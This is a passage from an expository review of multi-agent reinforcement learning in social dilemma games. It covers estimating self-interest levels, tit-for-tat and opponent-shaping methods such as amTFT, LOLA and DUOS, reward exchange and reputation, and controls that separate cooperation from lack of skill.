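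3. **Compare the totals.** After five repetitions with different random seeds, the researchers find the s with the highest average total reward. They then use Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one benchmark, to see which other values of s did significantly worse.
4. **Choose the level.** The estimate is the largest s that didn't do significantly worse than the best one.

They applied this method to three games from Melting Pot:

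| Game | Players | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because sharing didn't raise the total |

In Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing in a patch once agents have taken them all, the average total reward rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept 33% of their reward to 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, it rose more gradually, from 4,173 at 29% to 4,613 at 25%. The p-value for the increase in Clean Up was 0.06, which is significant only because Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would be the same as for Commons Harvest, so there is little evidence that the conflict in Clean Up is stronger.

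These figures are much lower than two thirds mostly because the games have more players. In a seven-player game with s = 0.25, an agent keeps 25% of its reward and each of the other six players gets 12.5%, so the agent gives its own reward twice as much weight as any one other player's. The ratio is also two to one at Apple-Pear's level of two thirds. It is five to two in Commons Harvest and three to one in the Coin Game. The comparison is approximate because the two-player values come from simple models with ideal policies, while the estimates for larger games also depend on how well the agents learn.

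The starting point of training matters too. Willis and colleagues trained agents that knew how to play alone but had never met other players. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their reward than the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimate is therefore closer to the amount of sharing needed to change selfish agents' behavior than to the minimum needed for cooperation to develop.

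### What a passed check leaves unproved

When a game passes the check, the result applies only to the settings researchers tested. Some settings of Gathering and Wolfpack produce no dilemma, so researchers need to check each new version of either game.

A payoff table for two policies also doesn't prove that either is the best available. In the Stag Hunt table, a forager gains nothing by switching to the hunting policy when its partner forages. Yasir and colleagues take this as evidence that the foragers had reached an equilibrium, and they also point to rewards just under the 2 that a plant is worth. But an equilibrium requires that no other policy does better, and the table contains only two. A stronger test would train a new agent against a fixed forager and check whether the new agent earns more. If it doesn't, that supports an equilibrium but doesn't prove one, because the new agent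 may have failed to learn a better policy.

The payoffs also cannot predict what agents will learn. In the three versions of Stag Hunt that Yasir and colleagues checked, two hunters earned between four and eight times as much as two foragers, and neither hunter had any reason to desert the other. Yet selfish agents settled on foraging in all three versions.

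## How have learning agents done, and what does a cooperative score show?

Two agents that leave each other's fruit alone earn a high total reward, even if either would lose badly to a defector. A score from two copies of one agent can't reveal that weakness, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use three measures. Let u(A, B) be the average reward of an agent that uses strategy A with a partner that uses B, and let C and D be pure cooperation and pure defection. The measures for a strategy X are:

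- **Self-match, u(X, X).** This is what the agent earns with a copy of itself.
- **Safety, u(X, D) − u(D, D).** This compares the agent's reward against a defector with what another defector would get. A negative number is a loss from exploitation.
- **Incentive to cooperate, u(C, X) − u(D, X).** This is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting against it.

For a pure cooperator, the three measures equal R, S − P and R − T. The last two are the negatives of the game's fear and greed. In the Coin Game, a pure cooperator scored 68, −58 and −41, and a pure defector scored 2, 0 and −58. The third measure is negative for both, so neither strategy gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

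Greed and fear are equal in the simple model of the Coin Game, but here fear is larger. If the number of coins was about the same in every pairing, the trained defector took about 60% of a cooperator's coins, while the model assumes half.

### Estimating a partner's cooperation

In 2018, Wang and colleagues tested an agent that estimates its partner's cooperation degree and answers with a slightly higher one. It works in four steps:

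1. **Collect examples.** The cooperative and defecting policies play many episodes, and the program saves short sequences of screenshots. It labels a sequence 1 if the partner was using the cooperative policy and 0 if it was using the defecting one.
2. **Train a detector.** A neural network learns to predict the label from the screenshots. It gets three to eight screenshots at a time in Apple-Pear and 40 to 70 in Gathering.
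3. **Estimate during play.** The network's output is a number between 0 and 1. Although it trained only on the two extremes, its output rose almost in a straight line with the true degree of mixed policies, so the researchers could convert one into the other.
4. **Respond.** The agent adds a small amount to the estimate and mixes its own two policies to match.

In Gathering, each new estimate has a weight of only 2%, so one unusual estimate barely changes the agent's behaviour, whereas in Apple-Pear the agent uses only the latest estimate.

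The small addition in the last step makes cooperation grow. Suppose it is 0.1 and the estimates are exact. Two agents that both start at 0 move to 0.1, then 0.2, and reach full cooperation after ten updates. Without the addition, they would keep copying each other's defection. Against a partner that always defects, the agent stays at 0.1. In the simple model of Apple-Pear, cooperating in a tenth of all episodes lowers its reward by only 0.025 per episode.

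Wang and colleagues paired two of these agents from four starting conditions: both cooperating, both defecting, and one of each in either order. The agents reached full cooperation every time. With accurate estimates, the rule leads to full cooperation from any start, so this result mainly tests the detector. It doesn't show that selfish agents discovered the value of cooperating.

Cooperation took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear and longer in Gathering, where the detector relies mainly on how often a partner fires its beam. According to the researchers, Apple-Pear was faster because an agent close to its favourite fruit takes it under either policy. The detector tends to count this as cooperation, so the other agent cooperates more. This error helps when both agents return cooperation, but it would also benefit a real defector.

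In the simple model, an agent reveals little by taking only its favourite fruit. A cooperator does this in every episode, and a defector facing a cooperator does it in half of them. An observer who initially considers the two policies equally likely should therefore put the probability of cooperation at two thirds after one such episode and at eight ninths after three. If the partner could never have reached the other fruit in those episodes, the probability should stay at one half.

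The next test used a partner that switched between full cooperation and full defection every 110 episodes. The agent earned more than if it had always cooperated, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for other intervals between 50 and 200 episodes, although the detector did worse when the partner switched quickly, because it needs several episodes to detect a change and by then the partner may be about to change again.

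These two comparisons are less demanding than they appear. The table below applies the simple model to a partner that cooperates in half of all episodes on a fixed schedule. The last column gives the incentive to cooperate.

| Agent | Own reward | Total reward | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.75 | 1.875 | −0.25 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1.625 | −0.25 |
| Matches the partner at once | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
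| Tosses a coin every episode | 0.875 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

An agent that ignores its partner and chooses by coin toss gets exactly the same two averages as a perfect reciprocator, and the two differ only in the last column. Wang and colleagues' tests of the detector make it unlikely that their agent acted at random, but the averages alone couldn't rule that out. Always defecting earns the agent the most in the table, because this partner never responds to how the agent treats it.

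### Tit-for-tat by value gained

Lerer and Peysakhovich's own strategy did much better than the pure ones on the incentive measure. They call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, which isn't possible on a grid, where a step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection. Instead, amTFT estimates how much a partner has gained by departing from cooperation:

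1. **Compare the moves.** On each step, the program compares the partner's move with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen in its place. If they match, the partner has gained nothing.
2. **Simulate the difference.** If they differ, the program plays out many copies of the game. In half of them the partner starts with its actual move, and in the other half with the cooperative one. Both agents cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain.
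3. **Add up the gains.** The agent cooperates as long as the total is below a threshold.
4. **Punish, then forgive.** Once the total passes the threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then clears the total and cooperates again.

In the Coin Game, a player that takes its partner's coin gains 1. In the simple model of the game, mutual defection leaves each player 0.5 per coin worse off than mutual cooperation, so punishment has to last for about four coins to make the defector lose twice what it gained.

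Counting gains instead of unexpected moves matters because there is often more than one good way to cooperate. A player may go up and then left to reach its own coin when the cooperative policy would have gone left and then up. The gain is zero, so amTFT carries on cooperating. For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy called Grim, which defects for the rest of the game after any move that differs from its own cooperative policy. These are the Coin Game scores, based on 1,000 games for each pairing:

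| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim did no better than pure defection because harmless differences triggered its switch to defection. Two copies of amTFT earned nearly as much as two pure cooperators, and amTFT's partner earned 65 by cooperating but 32 by defecting.

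amTFT's safety score is −16 because a defector can exploit it again each time it returns to cooperation. A defector earned far more against amTFT (32) than against another defector (2). Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

To test whether amTFT could teach cooperation, they also fixed one player's strategy and had a new selfish agent learn against it from scratch. The new agent learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT. This is stronger evidence than the scores in the table, because the new agent was free to try defecting and didn't find a way to do so that earned more reward.

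The method is limited in practice because it needs a copy of the game to run simulations during play. The researchers also tried a neural network that predicts the gains directly. Cooperative agents almost never take each other's coins, so the network had few examples of defection to learn from. After extra training on a mixture of cooperative, defecting and random moves, it could maintain cooperation, though less efficiently than the simulations.

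The evidence from their modified Pong is weaker because the reported results are inconsistent. amTFT has an incentive score of 2.5 in their summary, but in their full results a partner gets −4 whether it cooperates or defects, which would make the incentive about zero. For the Coin Game, the summary and full results agree.

Both amTFT and Wang and colleagues' agent carry information forward from earlier steps. Any agent that reciprocates in the Coin Game must do this, because the board doesn't show who took which coin. But memory alone isn't enough to ensure cooperation, since two agents with perfect memories can still end up defecting forever.

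### Shaping a partner's learning

Tit-for-tat responds to what a partner has done, while opponent shaping tries to influence what the partner will learn. An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed and adjusts its own to earn more against it. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent also calculates how its partner will adjust. If θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the numbers that define the two policies, an ordinary learner changes θ<sub>1</sub> to raise its payoff V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>). A LOLA agent changes θ<sub>1</sub> to raise

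V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub>),

where Δθ<sub>2</sub> is the partner's next learning step, which itself depends on θ<sub>1</sub>. An agent might, for instance, start taking its partner's coins whenever the partner takes one of its own. Taking coins then pays the partner less, and its next learning step leads away from doing so. The same calculation can also be used to train a partner into being exploited.

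Lee and colleagues describe how later methods changed what a shaper needs to know. LOLA and refinements such as POLA generally need the partner's rewards, its learning rule, and either its policy or a model of it. M-FOS, from 2022, treats a series of episodes as a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. It learns which series of policies earns the most reward while the partner keeps learning. SHAPER, from 2024, has the same goal, but its agent remembers its own observations from one episode to the next and has no access to the partner's policy or rewards.

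In November 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). Researchers normally write the rule an agent uses to learn from experience, but in DUOS a second neural network supplies it. Training adjusts this network to maximize the total reward an agent earns over its whole life, starting from a random policy. During play, the network uses only the agent's own experience.

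For the Coin Game, the rule is a set of multipliers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of coins the two players last took. The multipliers rescale the steps of an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. A multiplier of 1 leaves a step unchanged, and −1 would reverse it. An agent could therefore learn differently after its partner has taken the wrong coin.

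Lee and colleagues ran a tournament of five methods on the three-by-three version of the Coin Game. Each agent played 16 episodes with every opponent and could learn between episodes. Two of the entrants were an ordinary learner that uses PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and Reciprocator, which gives an agent extra reward for treating its partner as the partner has treated it. The self-play scores below are scaled so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1.

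| Method | Average reward per step against the others | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 0.334 | 0 |
| M-FOS | 0.194 | 0.774 |
| DUOS | 0.048 | 1 |
| PPO learner | −0.289 | 0.900 |
| Reciprocator | −0.559 | 0.954 |

The methods' ranking against each other is almost the reverse of their ranking in self-play. SHAPER did best against other methods and worst against itself. Against the PPO learner, it earned 0.534 per step while the learner got −0.754, so its high score came from exploitation.

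DUOS had the best self-play score, but the multipliers it learned were all between 0.99 and 1, so its rule was in effect that of an ordinary policy-gradient learner and it did no shaping. Lee and colleagues suggest that a rule that can only rescale steps may be too limited for shaping in this game. When two copies of DUOS played each other in training, each received credit for the average of their rewards, so its self-play results don't show what purely selfish training would produce.

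The raw rewards are less impressive than the scaled scores. Two copies of DUOS earned 0.014 each per step. An agent on this board needs about 1.4 steps on average to reach its next coin, so full cooperation would earn roughly 0.6 per step, allowing for the times when both coins land in the same cell. A coin adds 1 to the pair's total if its owner takes it alone and subtracts 1 if the other player does, so agents that ignore colour end up near zero. The ten pairings of different methods earned a combined reward of between −0.27 and 0.01 per step, so none of them cooperated to any real extent.

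A version of DUOS trained only in self-play did better, averaging 0.075 per step. M-FOS, trained mostly in self-play, reached 0.073. DUOS falls short partly because each agent starts from a random policy and earns almost nothing in the first few episodes.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS did shape its partner's behavior. By the end of 50 matches, an ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues reran the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have come from the way DUOS changed its policy over time. An agent's high cooperation rate may therefore mean that its partner is exploiting it. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of rounds.

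Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results, and they excluded two methods as a result. LOQA succeeded in one of three training runs with the settings from its paper and in none with those from its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Both checks used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unknown how either method would have done in the Coin Game.

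The results for some of the methods that stayed in the tournament also call for caution. M-FOS did better than in its original paper. Reciprocator needs about 25 episodes before its effect appears, but the tournament allowed only 16. Without Reciprocator, the order of the other four stays the same, but the average for DUOS drops to −0.087.

### Exchanging rewards and reputations

Agents can also cooperate because something added to the original game makes cooperation rewarding. Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE, a method that transfers reward between agents. When an agent does at least as well as it predicted, it sends its latest reward to its partner. The partner subtracts that number from its own average reward and sends back the difference. DRIVE then adds the difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the partner's.

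When one agent exploits the other, this exchange swaps the payoffs T and S. In the game with Bill and Rose's caps, a player who keeps a cap while the other gives would get 0 instead of 4, and the player who gave would get 4. Giving then earns more whatever the other player does. DRIVE agents that cooperate are following their own interests in the changed game, so their success isn't evidence that they would cooperate in the original.

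Altmann and colleagues wanted a method that keeps working when the size of the rewards changes during training. They tried four schedules for changing the rewards over 4,000 rounds. Rewards grew steadily to five times their original size in the first, shrank to less than 2% of it in the second, rose in steps in the third, and rose and fell while fading away in the fourth.

In the two-player Coin Game, DRIVE kept a high share of own-colour coins under all four reward schedules. The share dipped briefly under the last one, when rewards came close to zero and the dilemma almost vanished. MATE, a related method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, matched DRIVE when rewards stayed constant but did much worse when they changed. DRIVE also beat LOLA and POLA, whose results came from earlier papers rather than new runs.

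The percentage of an agent's collected coins that are its own colour does not show how many coins it collected. An agent that collects a single coin in an entire episode scores 100% if the coin is its own colour. The percentage needs to be reported with the number of coins collected, or an idle agent may appear cooperative.

DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. In Altmann and colleagues' two-player example, a defector that doesn't send its reward keeps the full T, while its partner is left with S. The agents in the experiments followed the protocol automatically. If they could choose when to report, they would be tempted to withhold their rewards, much as they are tempted to defect in the original game.

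Reputation can help when partners change too often for direct reciprocity. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* tests its method, COOPER, with ten agents that meet in random pairs. Each agent rates every other agent from −1 to 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. It updates them using its neighbours' ratings and its last two encounters with a partner. Nobody tells the agents what a good rating means or which behaviour deserves one.

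In one experiment, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents that defected unless a partner's rating was above 0.5. It learned to cooperate until its rating passed that level, and the others then cooperated with it. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with agents that always cooperated, since they would tolerate its defections. It didn't exploit them completely, apparently because other agents would have found out.

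When all ten agents learned together, COOPER produced more cooperation than PPO in the donation game. The improvement was only moderate in the Coin Game, where the researchers suggest that agents need more information about past behaviour.

The agents didn't always learn to reciprocate. In a fully connected network, they tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and to cooperate with those they had defected against. In a network with a few well-connected agents, the agents with few connections always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. A high cooperation rate can therefore arise from learned rules that give a partner little reward for having cooperated.

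### Telling cooperation from lack of skill

An agent may also leave its partner alone because it lacks the skill to do otherwise. In the experiment by Leibo and colleagues, larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack, and differences in skill may explain both results. The smaller networks may sometimes have been peaceful in Gathering because they aimed poorly, and may sometimes have hunted alone in Wolfpack because they couldn't manage to meet up. The researchers didn't measure either skill separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

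In a Prisoner's Dilemma, three kinds of agent can all get a high total with a copy of themselves. Other tests separate them:

| Kind of agent | Against a known defector | Partner's gain from cooperating | Can it defect when rewarded for doing so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Large loss | Negative | Yes |
| Selfish but unable to defect | Large loss | Negative | No |
| Reciprocates | Small loss | Positive | Yes |

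The first test should use a partner that is certain to defect, such as a hand-written program that heads for the nearest coin of any colour. Otherwise a small loss may only mean that the defector was weak. Researchers should also run the test with a known cooperator, because an agent that always defects has a perfect safety score.

An agent's skill needs to be tested without a partner. This is easy in Apple-Pear and the Coin Game because both kinds of item require the same movements. If a blue agent reliably fetches an apple from a certain cell but leaves a pear in the same cell, the reason can't be a lack of skill at moving. In Gathering, an agent's success at collecting apples doesn't show whether it can aim. To test aim, researchers would have to reward the agent directly for hitting a moving target and see whether a network of that size can learn to do it.

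Testing agents with unfamiliar partners shows whether their cooperation depends on habits they learned together. Lee and colleagues paired copies of DUOS from separate training runs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found similar levels of cooperation. Wang and colleagues' detector has not been tested this way, because every partner it met was a mixture of the two policies used to generate its training examples. Good test cases would be a cooperator that sometimes takes the wrong fruit by mistake and a slow defector that usually arrives too late to take any.

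The last control is to change the payoffs so that restraint no longer helps anyone. Altmann and colleagues' schedules mostly rescale the rewards, which preserves the dilemma and tests only whether a method can handle larger or smaller rewards. Removing the penalty from the Coin Game eliminates the dilemma, because taking a partner's coin then doesn't reduce the pair's total reward. Agents that observe only the board can't detect this change, so they need further training under the new rules. If selfish agents still leave the other colour's coins alone after that training, the dilemma can't be the reason.

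In Apple-Pear, researchers can run a similar test without changing any rewards, by placing the pear where the red agent can't reach it in time. If the pear is close to the blue agent, taking it adds almost 0.5 to the total. A blue agent that cooperates to raise the total should take the pear, while one that has merely learned to avoid pears will leave it.
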